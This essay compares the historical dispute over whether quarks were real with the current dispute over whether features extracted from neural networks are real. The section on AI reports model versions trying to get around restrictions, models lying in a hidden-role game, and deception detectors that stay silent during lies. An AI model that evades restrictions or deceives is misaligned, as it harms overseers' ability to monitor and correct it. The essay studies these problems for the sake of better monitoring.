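# Were quarks real, and are the features inside AI models? Gell-Mann, Feynman and the evidence for hidden mechanisms

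## Why ask whether quarks or features are real?

Quarks are the constituents of protons, neutrons and the many other particles that are subject to the strong nuclear force. Several physicists proposed them independently in 1963 and 1964, and for about ten years physicists disagreed over whether quarks were pieces of matter or a device for calculation that happened to give right answers. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside artificial neural networks, now have a similar dispute. They extract "features" from a network, such as a pattern that appears when the network processes text about deception, and disagree over whether these features are parts the network uses or products of the extraction method.

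Most physicists had accepted quarks by the mid-1970s, according to *The quark model* (2023), a notice of the theorist Chris Llewellyn Smith's recollections of the period. The dispute over features inside AI models is still open. The quark dispute is a useful comparison because we can ask what evidence settled it and whether similar evidence exists for features.

### Hadrons and quarks

Physicists call a particle that is affected by the strong force a hadron. In the 1950s accelerators produced dozens of new hadrons, and Science News (2014) reports that some physicists complained that botanical names would be easier to learn. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), showed that hadrons fell into families, much as the chemical elements do in the periodic table. The families had gaps, and experimenters soon found particles that filled them. The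 sizes of the families were also suggestive, because they matched the sizes one gets by combining the members of a single set of three.

The difficulty was electric charge. Every particle that anyone had detected had a charge that was a whole-number multiple of the proton's. The simplest way to build the hadrons from three ingredients gives one of them (the "up" quark) a charge of +2/3 and the other two ("down" and "strange") −1/3 each. A proton is two ups and a down (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), and a neutron is one up and two downs (2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0). A positive pion, one of the lighter hadrons, pairs an up with the antiparticle of a down, whose charge is +1/3, for a total of 1. The charges add up to a whole number in every combination that occurs. When Gell-Mann tried to explain this by telephone to Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European laboratory CERN, Weisskopf answered, "Please, Murray,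 let us be serious; this is an international call."

Nobody has ever isolated a quark. Physicists now explain this by confinement, which means that quarks exist only bound inside hadrons. Trying to pull one out supplies the energy to create a new quark and antiquark, so only more hadrons emerge. In 1964 no such theory existed, and the absence of isolated quarks seemed a reason to doubt the idea. Many theorists also held that no hadron was more basic than any other and that all of them were, in some sense, made of each other, which would make it a mistake to search for their ingredients.

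### Networks and features

An artificial neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one, largely by multiplying, adding and applying a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The fixed numbers used in these calculations are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values and let an algorithm adjust them, over trillions of attempts at predicting the next word, to make the right word more likely. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron.

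A feature is a property that the network supposedly represents by means of those numbers. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example: if a network always fires in one particular way when it receives images of clowns, that pattern is its clown feature. People use the word "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing outside that the pattern stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from the philosophy of mind, calling the internal pattern the vehicle and the thing represented the content. The doubt about features is whether the network contains a vehicle, a pattern whose function is to carry that content. Nobody doubts that clowns or deception exist.

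Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, rather than each representing one feature. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes a passage describing the simpler, ideal case, an image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. The usual explanation for why real neurons differ is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. If a layer had only two neurons, every activation would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature could be an arrow on the sheet pointing in any direction, not just along an edge. The sheet has room for only two arrows at right angles, but for many more if they may overlap. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a very large number of arrows that barely overlap. To look for them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds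 activations from a few active units out of a large set. The neutral name for such a unit is a latent, but many researchers call it a feature, which takes for granted the point in dispute.

Williams and colleagues, following philosophers of science, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A pattern can be present in a network without being part of any mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress the difference between information that a network represents and information that its later computations use. They point to language models that encode grammatical properties their training task does not require. Finding such a property in the activations shows that the model encodes it, but does not yet explain anything the model does.

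### Realism and instrumentalism

In philosophy, realists hold that when a theory succeeds, the unobserved things it refers to exist. Instrumentalists hold that those things need only be useful for prediction, and that the theory's success gives no further reason to believe they exist.

Sometimes the instrumentalist is plainly right. Suppose the average family in some country has 1.9 children. A planner who expects 10,000 families in a new town can use that figure to provide for 19,000 children and will probably not be far wrong. But the figure only summarises many families, and no actual family has 1.9 children.

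Fractional charge also invited doubt about whether quarks were real. Hadrons have whole-number charges, and thirds appeared only in the calculations. Discover's *The Terror of Error. Murray Gell-Mann, Part 2* raises the possibility that quarks were "a fancy kind of accounting device".

Atoms are the standard example on the other side. Nineteenth-century chemists used them to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, but some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, accepted the proportions without believing in atoms. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far tiny grains suspended in a liquid should wander if molecules were constantly hitting them. A few years later Jean Perrin measured the wandering and used it to calculate how many molecules a standard quantity of matter contains. His number agreed with estimates from quite different phenomena. By 1909 Ostwald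 accepted that atoms were real, although nobody had yet seen one. If atoms were only a bookkeeping device, it would have been a remarkable coincidence for such different experiments to give the same count.

The two attitudes therefore have different practical consequences. If quarks are real objects, they should deflect a fast electron and have the same charge in every experiment that measures it. We would have no reason to expect anything of them outside the calculations that use them if they were only a bookkeeping device. Similarly, someone who thinks a feature is real expects it to matter on inputs that weren't used to find it.

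### Two ways of being unobserved

Quarks and features are both "unobserved", but in different senses. Physicists cannot take a quark out of a hadron and examine it, so they have to infer its properties from what hadrons do.

Nothing in a network is hidden in this way, since anyone with access to the model can read every parameter and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the numbers as "opaque to a human reader", and nobody knows how to divide them into meaningful parts.

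A small example shows why reading the numbers does not settle the division. Take the layer with two neurons again, and let its activation for some input be (3, 1). One can describe this as three steps along the first axis and one along the second:

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1).

One can equally describe it as two steps along one diagonal and one along the other:

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

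Both descriptions are exact. The candidate features are the two neurons if the first is right, and two diagonal patterns across both neurons if the second is right. Measuring the 3 and the 1 more precisely would not help anyone choose between the descriptions. Activations from many inputs help somewhat, because one description may need fewer arrows at a time, and a sparse autoencoder looks for descriptions like that. But as *Methodological disaster zone* points out, a perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine a unique set of features. A description that is simple for a researcher also may not match how the network computes.

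Features can be real even if there is more than one good way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues note that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these divisions is the true one, since mechanisms can sit inside other mechanisms. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they reject the demand that it mirror a single "real" structure. This view is milder than instrumentalism because it accepts that organs and cells both exist and have effects. Evidence that a feature had no effects would count against its being real.

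Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the particle physicists of 1964, who could not adjust a single quark inside a proton. Quanta Magazine describes researchers editing a chosen activation and watching the output change, or copying activations from one prompt into the processing of another.

### Who disagreed with whom

The sharpest dispute about whether quarks were real was between Gell-Mann and George Zweig, both of whom had proposed them. Popular accounts of the period often contrast Gell-Mann with Richard Feynman, his colleague at Caltech, and the two did argue. Discover's *The Man Who Found Quarks and Made Sense of the Universe*, for example, describes them debating passionately over many years.

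Zweig, who had done his doctorate under Feynman, wrote up his version at CERN in early 1964 and called the particles aces. In *Memories of Murray and the Quark Model* (2010), Zweig recalls that his aces were constituents that moved around inside hadrons, while Gell-Mann used quarks as ingredients of a mathematical model, from which he abstracted relations before throwing the model away. When Zweig returned to Caltech that autumn and explained his ideas, Gell-Mann exclaimed, "Oh, the concrete quark model. That's for blockheads!" Their joint article for *Scientific American* fell through in 1972 because they still could not agree on what constituent quarks were. In a later interview for the Academy of Achievement, however, Gell-Mann maintained that by "mathematical" he had always meant real but trapped inside the hadrons.

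Feynman was not simply Gell-Mann's opponent either. In 1964 he disliked Zweig's constituents as much as Gell-Mann did, and Zweig remembers him becoming visibly irritated at the explanation. Four years later Feynman visited the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where experimenters were firing electrons at protons. The theorist James Bjorken, in *Feynman and Partons*, recalls that Feynman needed only an evening to interpret their results as collisions with point-like constituents, which he called partons. Feynman did not commit to saying that they were quarks. In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *Feynman's partons*, Gell-Mann complains that Feynman "didn't want to say quarks", meaning that he believed in constituents but would not use the right name for them. In 1977 Feynman nominated both Gell-Mann and Zweig for the Nobel Prize.

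Others were blunter. At a conference in 1966, someone asked Richard Dalitz, the leading user of the quark model for classifying hadrons, whether the model relied on physical quarks. He replied that the model would be of no interest if there were no real particles.

### What depends on the answer for AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already uses features labelled "deception" as evidence. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes episodes in which early versions of a model tried to get around restrictions while features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active. Anthropic took this to indicate that those versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written reasoning left this unclear. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the same card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts from training and flagged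 those in which features for deception and other worrying concepts reached the 99th percentile of activation.

The demand for such methods is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic is turning towards monitoring partly because more of the newest models' thinking happens without being put into words, so reading what a model writes may catch less.

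All of this depends on the labels, and a label can be wrong in more than one way. One problem is a detector that fires too readily. Researchers train classifiers called probes on a model's activations to tell two kinds of example apart. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites probes that separate deceptive from honest responses by Llama 3.3 70B with scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The same probes partly fire on scenarios that are merely about deception, so one could presumably fire when a model is helping a novelist write a chapter about a swindler.

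A detector that stays quiet during a lie is more dangerous, because people will take its silence as a sign of honesty. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a hidden-role game that rewards lying, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned deception-labelled latents up and down and the model kept lying, although the same method did keep bananas out of the text when applied to a latent labelled for bananas.

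The study is small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and describes its findings as preliminary. It also doesn't establish whether the models had no distinct deception feature or had one that the automatic labelling missed. In either case, someone relying on the labels to detect deception could miss it.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tests probes in settings where the transcript cannot reveal the lie, and reports that they can catch deception that a model never puts into words. In one setting, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times, kept the question only if all ten answers agreed, and then used a hint to push the model towards a different answer.

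A deception detector can work without having found the mechanism behind the deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that a deception feature might be causally important or might be only a "side product" of deceiving. A side product can still be a useful signal, as smoke is for fire, but the difference matters when conditions change. If the model uses the feature to deceive, it can lose the feature and keep deceiving only if it has another way to do so. If the feature is a side product, further training or an unfamiliar kind of deception might remove the signal without stopping the deception.

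## What did Gell-Mann mean by calling quarks mathematical?

The 1964 paper that named quarks contrasts "physical particles" with "purely mathematical entities", and Gell-Mann appeared to expect quarks to be the latter. He later insisted that he had meant real quarks trapped inside hadrons. His wording is easier to understand given that the symmetry he had found among hadrons did not require them to have constituents.

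### Families of hadrons

Physicists describe a hadron by its mass, electric charge, spin (a fixed amount of angular momentum) and strangeness (a whole number whose total the strong force never changes). Hadrons of the same spin form regular patterns when plotted by charge and strangeness. Gell-Mann (1961), in *The Eightfold Way*, and Yuval Ne'eman independently explained these patterns by a symmetry called SU(3), a set of transformations that mix three basic states into one another while keeping the total probability the same. If the symmetry were exact, all the hadrons in a pattern would have the same mass. Because it is only approximate, their masses differ, but in a regular way.

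SU(3) allows only certain family sizes, among them 1, 3, 8 and 10. In the early 1960s experimenters knew of nine hadrons that seemed to belong to a family of ten. Four had strangeness 0 and masses near 1,232 MeV (a proton's mass is 938 MeV), three had strangeness −1 and masses near 1,385 MeV, and two had strangeness −2 and masses near 1,533 MeV. Gell-Mann predicted that the missing member would have strangeness −3 and charge −1. He also predicted a mass of about 1,680 MeV, because each step in strangeness added about 150 MeV. Experimenters found the particle, the omega-minus, in 1964. Its mass is 1,672 MeV.

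This prediction made most physicists accept SU(3), but it did not use quarks. Gell-Mann extrapolated a pattern, much as a chemist could use the periodic table to predict an element without knowing anything about electrons. What quarks add is a reason for the pattern. There are exactly ten ways to choose three quarks from up (u), down (d) and strange (s) if the order does not matter:

| Strange quarks | Combinations | Charges | Mass (MeV) |
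|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | uuu, uud, udd, ddd | +2, +1, 0, −1 | 1,232 |
| 1 | uus, uds, dds | +1, 0, −1 | 1,385 |
| 2 | uss, dss | 0, −1 | 1,533 |
| 3 | sss | −1 | 1,672 |

The charges match those of the observed particles, and the steps in mass make sense if a strange quark is about 150 MeV heavier than the other two. If order does matter, there are 27 combinations, which SU(3) sorts into families of 10, 8, 8 and 1. The proton and neutron belong to a family of eight. Physicists call all these three-quark hadrons baryons. Mesons, such as the pion, pair a quark with an antiquark. This gives nine combinations, which SU(3) sorts into a family of eight and a single particle.

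The mathematics of SU(3) therefore points to a family of three, from which one can build all the others. But "there was no sign of triplets in the data", as the physicist Steven Frautschi says in Caltech's *50 Years of Quarks*. At a summer school in 1961, Richard Dalitz repeatedly asked Gell-Mann why he was ignoring the triplet, and Gell-Mann evaded the question.

In March 1963 Robert Serber, a theorist at Columbia University, raised the idea of a triplet again over lunch. Serber remembered it being new to Gell-Mann, who worked out the charges on a napkin, but Gell-Mann told Science News that he had already tried the triplet and ignored it because fractional charge "seemed so crazy". In 1997, more than thirty years after the lunch, Gell-Mann recalled deciding the next day that the triplet particles might always stay inside hadrons, in which case they would not conflict with any experiment.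 If that memory is accurate, he had the idea of trapped quarks before he published anything about them.

### Hadrons made of each other

Many theorists in 1964 did not want to explain hadrons as combinations of more basic particles. Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, led a group who hoped to explain them by a "bootstrap", in which every hadron exists because of the others. The rho meson, for example, might help produce the force that forms it. Two pions can attract each other by exchanging a rho, and this attraction might briefly bind them into a rho.

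Chew hoped that this sort of consistency would determine everything about hadrons. The theory would be a table giving the likelihood of every outcome of every collision. The table would have to respect relativity, have probabilities that add up to 1, and have entries that vary with energy in the smooth way physicists associate with causes preceding their effects. If only one table met these general conditions, physicists would not need to assume any particular particle in advance.

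Chew (1970), in *Quark or Bootstrap*, admitted that it would be a "crushing disappointment" if a few arbitrary entities could explain all of hadron physics by 1980. He argued that discovering a quark would not settle the question, because a new particle with a quark's charge might be one more hadron, as dependent on the rest as any other. Failing to find quarks would not settle it either, because a theory can start from fundamental fields that do not correspond to any detectable particle. Chew expected many experiments and calculations to shift opinion gradually.

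Gell-Mann took the bootstrap seriously. His *A Schematic Model of Baryons and Mesons* (1964) begins by presenting it as a promising explanation of the eightfold way. The paper then introduces quarks to answer the narrower question of how hadrons respond to electromagnetism and to the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay.

### Keeping the algebra and discarding the model

Gell-Mann first considered a triplet with whole-number charges, which worked only if he added a fourth particle. Fractional charges made the fourth particle unnecessary. He then wrote a field theory of the three quarks, meaning a set of equations in which each kind of quark is a field spread through space. He used it to find relations among the "currents" of the hadrons, which determine how a hadron absorbs light or undergoes beta decay. Experimenters can therefore measure the effects of the currents without seeing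 a quark.

The relations concern what happens when one applies two operations in different orders. If you turn a book a quarter-turn about one axis and then a quarter-turn about another, it ends up in a different position than if you had made the turns in the opposite order. For small turns, the difference amounts to a turn about the third axis. The charges that belong to Gell-Mann's currents obey a rule of the same type,

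F₁F₂ − F₂F₁ = iF₃,

with similar rules for the other pairs among the eight charges of SU(3). Here i is the square root of −1. Rules like this can hold exactly even though the hadrons in a family have different masses.

Gell-Mann discarded the field theory once he had found the rules. In another 1964 paper, he compared his method to a French recipe in which the cook prepares a piece of pheasant between two slices of veal and then discards the veal. *On the history of the strong interaction* (2012) quotes his remark that quarks "presumably are not real but we may use them".

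He had good reasons to work this way. The usual method of calculating with a field theory starts with particles that do not interact and adds the force as a series of small corrections. The force between hadrons is so strong that there was no reason to expect the corrections to be small. The rules for the currents could also be right even if everything else in the model was wrong.

It was also an old habit, which Zweig traces to a 1957 paper where Gell-Mann remarked that the symmetries of his model might be correct even if the use of field theory was unjustified. In his 1961 report on the eightfold way, Gell-Mann built the baryons out of invented particles to which he attached "no physical significance". A summary of Zweig's later chapter, *Murray Gell-Mann* (2025), describes a series of such toy theories, the last of which contained mathematical quarks and no strong force.

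The method produced results that experimenters could check. In 1965 Stephen Adler and William Weisberger used the rules for the currents to connect the beta decay of the neutron with the rates at which pions scatter off protons, which had seemed largely unrelated. The connection agreed well with measurements, although deriving it required an extra approximation. In *Current Topics in Particle Physics*, a 1966 talk at Berkeley, Gell-Mann said that an optimist would take this as support for both the rules and the approximation, while a pessimist could say that both were wrong and the errors cancelled.

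So an instrumentalist, who treated quarks only as a tool for calculation, could make successful predictions. But these successes were evidence for the relations among the currents, which Gell-Mann had chosen because they might hold whether or not hadrons contained quarks.

### Zweig's aces

Zweig started from an experimental result that looked wrong. In April 1963 a group of experimenters published a paper on the phi meson, which has a mass of 1,019 MeV. They saw it decay into two kaons, mesons with a mass of about 495 MeV each, which left only about 30 MeV as energy of motion. They saw no sign of another possible decay, into a rho and a pion, which would have left about 100 MeV. This looked wrong because a decay usually goes faster when more energy is left over, since the products then have more ways to move apart.

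Zweig calculated that something was suppressing the second decay by a factor of at least a hundred. The experimenters put the discrepancy at about a factor of ten and noted that their estimates were uncertain by that much. Zweig's supervisor, Feynman, lectured him on how unreliable experiments were. But Feynman had also taught him that everything that can happen in the strong interactions does happen, and as strongly as possible. The known exceptions came from symmetries, and no known symmetry forbade this decay.

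Zweig explained it by supposing that mesons have parts. In his model, the phi consists of a strange ace and its antiparticle, and the rho and the pion contain only the other two kinds of ace and their antiparticles. When a meson decays, its ace and anti-ace move apart, and a new ace and anti-ace appear between them. Each of the original particles then joins one of the new ones. A phi therefore always decays into one meson containing the strange ace and another containing the strange anti-ace, which describes two kaons but not a rho and a pion. To get a rho and a pion, the original pair would have to destroy each other, and Zweig simply assumed that this did not happen.

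His rule later turned out to be approximate. About 15% of phi mesons decay into three pions, many of them through a rho meson, and Zweig says the suppression is still somewhat mysterious even with the modern theory. The rule remains an important difference between his model and SU(3), because it forbids decays that SU(3) permits and gives the relative strengths of many decays that do occur. Zweig got these results by following individual aces from one hadron into the next, and he found it hard to imagine that things that obeyed such rules were not real.

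The same picture gave him the masses of several mesons. Zweig assumed that the square of a meson's mass is the sum of two contributions, one from each constituent. Let the contribution be a for an up or down ace and b for a strange one, with antiparticles contributing the same. The K*, a heavier relative of the kaon, contains one of each kind, so

m²(ρ) = 2a,  m²(φ) = 2b,  m²(K*) = a + b = [m²(φ) + m²(ρ)]/2.

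With modern masses of 1,019 MeV for the phi and 775 MeV for the rho, the predicted K* mass is

√[(1,019² + 775²)/2] ≈ 905 MeV.

The measured mass is between 892 and 896 MeV, depending on the charge, so the prediction is off by little more than 1%. Zweig also predicted that the omega meson would have the same mass as the rho, because it contains the same kinds of ace. The omega's mass is 783 MeV, so this prediction is also off by about 1%.

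The K* relation is weaker evidence for constituents than it looks, because the theorist Susumu Okubo had already derived it from SU(3) without assuming that mesons were made of anything. Assuming constituents did let theorists connect meson masses with baryon masses, since the same heavy strange quark should raise both. André Petermann, a theorist at CERN, used this connection to estimate differences between meson masses from differences between baryon masses. He submitted his paper a few days before Gell-Mann's, but it did not appear until 1965 and almost nobody noticed it.

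### Serber's magnetic moments

Serber had tried a different test within a few days of his lunch with Gell-Mann. Protons and neutrons behave like small magnets, and physicists measure their strength in units called nuclear magnetons. One nuclear magneton is the strength expected of a simple spinning particle with the proton's charge and mass. The expected strength is proportional to charge divided by mass. If a quark inside a proton behaves as though it had a third of the proton's mass, the thirds in its charge and mass cancel, giving +2 nuclear magnetons for an up quark and −1 for a down quark.

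One cannot just add up the three quarks, because they do not all spin in the same direction. The two ups in a proton spin parallel to each other, and quantum mechanics then fixes how much each kind of quark contributes on average. The ups together count as 4/3 of an up quark, and the down counts as −1/3 of a down quark because it tends to spin the opposite way. In a neutron, up and down change places. The results are

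proton: (4/3)(2) − (1/3)(−1) = 3,

neutron: (4/3)(−1) − (1/3)(2) = −2.

The measured values are 2.79 and −1.91. The ratio is a better test than the separate values because it doesn't depend on the assumed quark mass. The predicted ratio is 3/(−2) = −1.5, and the measured ratio is −1.46.

This calculation convinced Serber that quarks were right, although he never published it. Other theorists soon derived the same ratio from SU(6), a larger symmetry that combines SU(3) with spin. This revived the hope that the successes of quarks merely reflected some general symmetry, and Dalitz conceded in 1965 that they might. But theorists later proved that SU(6) could not be an exact symmetry of a theory that obeys relativity, so SU(6) itself needed an explanation. Quarks would explain it if they moved fairly slowly and the forces between them hardly depended on their spin or type.

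### Three identical quarks

Serber's calculation relied on two up quarks being in the same place with parallel spins, which was a serious problem for the quark model. Quarks have spin 1/2, like electrons, and the exclusion principle says that two identical particles of spin 1/2 cannot occupy the same state. This is why the electrons in an atom don't all crowd into the lowest level. More exactly, the mathematical description of the particles has to change sign when one swaps any two of them. Physicists can prove this from relativity and quantum mechanics, and they call the result the spin-statistics theorem.

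The omega-minus breaks the rule most clearly. It consists of three strange quarks with their spins aligned. Because it is the lightest hadron of its kind, all three should be in the lowest state of motion, so swapping two of them changes nothing. Zweig knew about the problem and assumed someone would eventually solve it, since the model worked so well otherwise. Gell-Mann said many years later that this problem had been his main objection to concrete quarks.

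One response was to give up on real quarks. *Color, from baryon spectroscopy to qcd* explains that the theorem does not apply to quarks if they are a mathematical fiction. Dalitz instead kept them real and supposed that their positions supplied the missing change of sign. That arrangement normally belongs to an excited state with a lot of kinetic energy, so the force between quarks would have to be very strange to make it the lowest-energy state. Dalitz gave up the idea in 1967.

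Oscar Greenberg found a better answer in 1964. He had spent two years studying generalisations of the usual rules for identical particles, and his *Discovery of the Color Degree of Freedom in Particle Physics* (2008) describes how this prepared him for the problem. In one of these generalisations, up to three particles can share a state. This amounts to giving each quark a hidden label with three possible values, which physicists now call its colour. If the three quarks in an omega-minus have different colours, they are no longer identical. Their colours can then supply the change of sign when two quarks swap, and everything else about them can stay the same.

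In 1965 Moo-Young Han and Yoichiro Nambu proposed three triplets of quarks, which also gives quarks a label with three possible values. They gave every quark a whole-number electric charge. *The color charge degree of freedom in particle physics* (2008) notes that these charges turned out to conflict with experiment, but that Han and Nambu also introduced eight carriers of the force between quarks, now called gluons.

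Colour again raised the question of what was real. A group at Dubna in the Soviet Union introduced a similar label in 1965. According to Pronskikh (2025), in *Two Shades of Quark Color*, the group took quarks to be real objects but used colour only to make their descriptions consistent, whereas Han and Nambu made it the source of a force. Many physicists disliked the idea in any form. Greenberg recalls, in *From Wigner's Supermultiplet Theory to Quantum Chromodynamics*, that a hidden property of particles nobody had seen "seemed doubly outrageous". Colour solved a problem that the quark model had created, and independent measurements supported it only later.

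Gell-Mann also objected to concrete quarks because of their mass. If quarks could exist on their own, accelerators should have produced them, unless they were too heavy. Supporters of concrete quarks typically supposed that a quark had a mass of at least 5,000 MeV. The three quarks in a proton would then total at least 15,000 MeV, and the force between them would have to cancel nearly all of that to leave the proton's mass of 938 MeV.

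In a hydrogen atom the binding energy is tens of thousands of times smaller than the electron's mass, so it makes sense to describe the atom as one electron and one proton. With quarks this heavy, the binding energy would be large enough to create extra quarks and antiquarks. Gell-Mann argued at Berkeley that a meson would then be a "terrible mixture" of states with one pair, two pairs and so on. That would make it hard to explain why counting two quarks in a meson and three in a baryon worked so well.

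### Did "mathematical" mean "trapped inside"?

At the end of the 1964 paper, Gell-Mann speculates about how quarks would behave if they were physical objects with a finite mass. He adds that they would be purely mathematical "in the limit of infinite mass". He then recommends a search for quarks at the highest energies, which "would help to reassure us of the non-existence of real quarks".

In a 1997 recording, *Writing up the quarks. Real, mathematical or fictitious particles*, Gell-Mann said he had wanted a word for particles that could come out of hadrons and be useful in laboratories and industry. He chose "real" because he imagined philosophers asking how he could call something real if nobody could ever observe it by itself. He now called that choice "a huge mistake". He said quarks of infinite mass were his way of describing quarks that cannot get out of hadrons.

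Gell-Mann's 1964 paper can be read to mean that nobody could ever see a quark alone, because producing one of infinite mass would take infinite energy. But theorists also let a particle's mass go to infinity to remove it from a theory, and a reader in 1964 could easily have taken his wording that way. The wording does not settle which he meant.

Gell-Mann also pointed to his 1966 Berkeley talk as evidence, and the talk does contain the passage he remembered. In it, he describes mathematical quarks as the limit of light, real quarks behind a barrier as the barrier becomes infinitely high, which is close to the modern idea of confinement. Just before that passage, however, he considers light quarks behind a very high barrier and says that it is still "difficult to believe" that hadrons are made primarily of quarks. His reason is that hadrons are mostly, if not entirely, made of one another.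 He adds that the quarks in the quark model are mathematical whether or not real quarks exist, and he guesses that they arise from the algebra of currents. These remarks suggest that he did not think hadrons were made of trapped quarks.

Gell-Mann's lectures at Schladming, Austria, in February 1972, which Zweig quotes at length, are even harder to reconcile with his later account. In one passage he jokes that if quarks are fictitious there will never be a "quarkonics industry", which does agree with what he said in 1997 about industrial use. But he goes on to say that fictitious quarks have the advantage of leaving hadrons with no basic constituents. Hadrons would act as if they were made of quarks, "but no quarks exist", and the quark and bootstrap pictures could be two descriptions of the same thing.

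He also warned there that taking too much from the model might leave physicists with "real quarks, and perhaps even with free real quarks". He would not have needed to add "free" if "real" had only meant "able to come out". He also used colour as an argument against real quarks. The colours in a hadron always cancel, and he thought it would be hard to impose such a restriction on real objects.

The unfinished article for *Scientific American* dates from the same month. The draft that Gell-Mann and the editor Frank Bello rewrote says that quarks "may have no independent existence", which could describe real particles that are trapped. But it also says that the quark model may be "nothing more than a useful mathematical construct", and that phrase could not describe trapped particles.

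Chris Llewellyn Smith, who was Dalitz's student in the 1960s, finds Gell-Mann's later claim hard to reconcile with what he said at the time. He points in particular to a 1971 talk in which Gell-Mann took his results from a theory of free quarks, with no force between them, and was not yet ready to add gluons. Llewellyn Smith asks what could confine the quarks in a theory where nothing acts on them. He thinks Gell-Mann had very good reasons to call quarks mathematical at first, and is surprised only that he went on doing so for so long.

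The historian Vizgin is more favourable to Gell-Mann in *How Did Quarks Appear in the Theory of Elementary Particles*, judging that he came closest to the modern view because he believed that quarks exist only inside hadrons, while Zweig thought they might exist freely. Vizgin is right about free quarks, since Gell-Mann doubted from the start that anyone would ever isolate one. But Zweig was closer to the modern view about what hadrons are made of. The most likely reading of the record is that Gell-Mann always allowed for quarks that could not escape from hadrons, but did not believe that hadrons were actually made of quarks until after the Schladming lectures.

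His view was already changing in 1972. In *Current Algebra*, a paper from that year, he and Harald Fritzsch still say that quarks are "probably not real particles", but they also discuss whether gluons might carry colour. In 1973 they and Heinrich Leutwyler proposed the theory now called quantum chromodynamics, in which coloured gluons bind the quarks. This finally gave physicists a force that could keep real quarks inside hadrons.

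## What did Feynman mean by a parton?

Feynman used the word parton for any point-like constituent of a fast-moving hadron. The word does not specify the constituent's charge or spin, or whether it is a quark. He coined it in the summer of 1968 while working on collisions between protons, and that August he used it to explain an experiment with electrons.

### Firing electrons at protons

The experiment took place at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), whose two-mile accelerator started up in 1967. Physicists from SLAC and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent a beam of electrons through liquid hydrogen, in which nearly every nucleus is a single proton. Electrons make good probes because the strong force does not affect them, and physicists already knew very accurately how they respond to electric charge. Large magnets collected the electrons that came out at a chosen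 angle and sorted them by energy. The detectors did not record what was left of the proton.

Bloom, Coward and colleagues (1969), in *High Energy Inelastic e-p Scattering at 6° and 10°*, give results for beam energies from 7 to 17 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). If an electron has energy E before the collision and E′ after it, and comes out at an angle θ, two numbers describe what happened:

ν = E − E′,  Q² = 2EE′(1 − cos θ).

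The quantity ν (the Greek letter nu) is the energy the electron lost, and Q² measures how hard the collision was. An electron that starts with 14.9 GeV and comes out at 10° with 8.9 GeV has ν = 6 GeV and Q² of about 4 GeV². Collisions with higher Q² reveal finer detail.

Most physicists expected collisions that transferred a lot of momentum to be rare. Earlier experiments had shown that a proton is about 10⁻¹³ cm across, with its charge apparently spread throughout it. *The Discovery of Quarks* (Riordan, 1992) explains that the probability of an electron bouncing off a proton and leaving it intact fell roughly as the twelfth power of the momentum transferred, compared with roughly the fourth power for a point charge. Doubling the momentum transfer therefore made these collisions about 4,000 times rarer, compared with about 16 times for a point charge.

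In late 1967 the group began measuring collisions that excited the proton or broke it apart. Physicists call the most violent of these collisions deep inelastic scattering. Kendall, one of the group's leaders, recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Deep Inelastic Scattering* (1990), that the predictions used to plan the experiment had been 10 to 100 times too low.

At first the group disagreed about what the high counts meant. An electron can also lose energy by emitting light as it passes through the hydrogen, which makes it look like one that lost energy to a proton. To correct for this, the group needed measurements over a wide range of energies. MIT and SLAC made the corrections separately, and their answers agreed to within a few per cent. By the spring of 1968 it was clear that the excess was real. As Q² increased, the probability of deep inelastic scattering fell much more slowly than the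 probability of scattering that left the proton intact.

Riordan compares this with Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus, which Rutherford inferred because far more particles bounced off gold atoms at large angles than a smeared-out atom would allow. Members of the SLAC-MIT group saw that their own data suggested small, hard objects inside the proton. But before Jerome Friedman presented the results at a conference in Vienna, they voted that he should not say so, against his wishes. Wolfgang Panofsky, the director of SLAC, did not know about the vote, and said in his own talk at the conference that theorists were considering whether the data reflected "point-like, charged structures within the nucleon" (a proton or neutron).

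The group had some reason to be careful. According to a popular theory called vector meson dominance, the photon that passes between the electron and the proton briefly turns into a meson, such as the rho. Electron scattering would then be a kind of collision between hadrons and need not involve anything point-like.

### Bjorken's scaling

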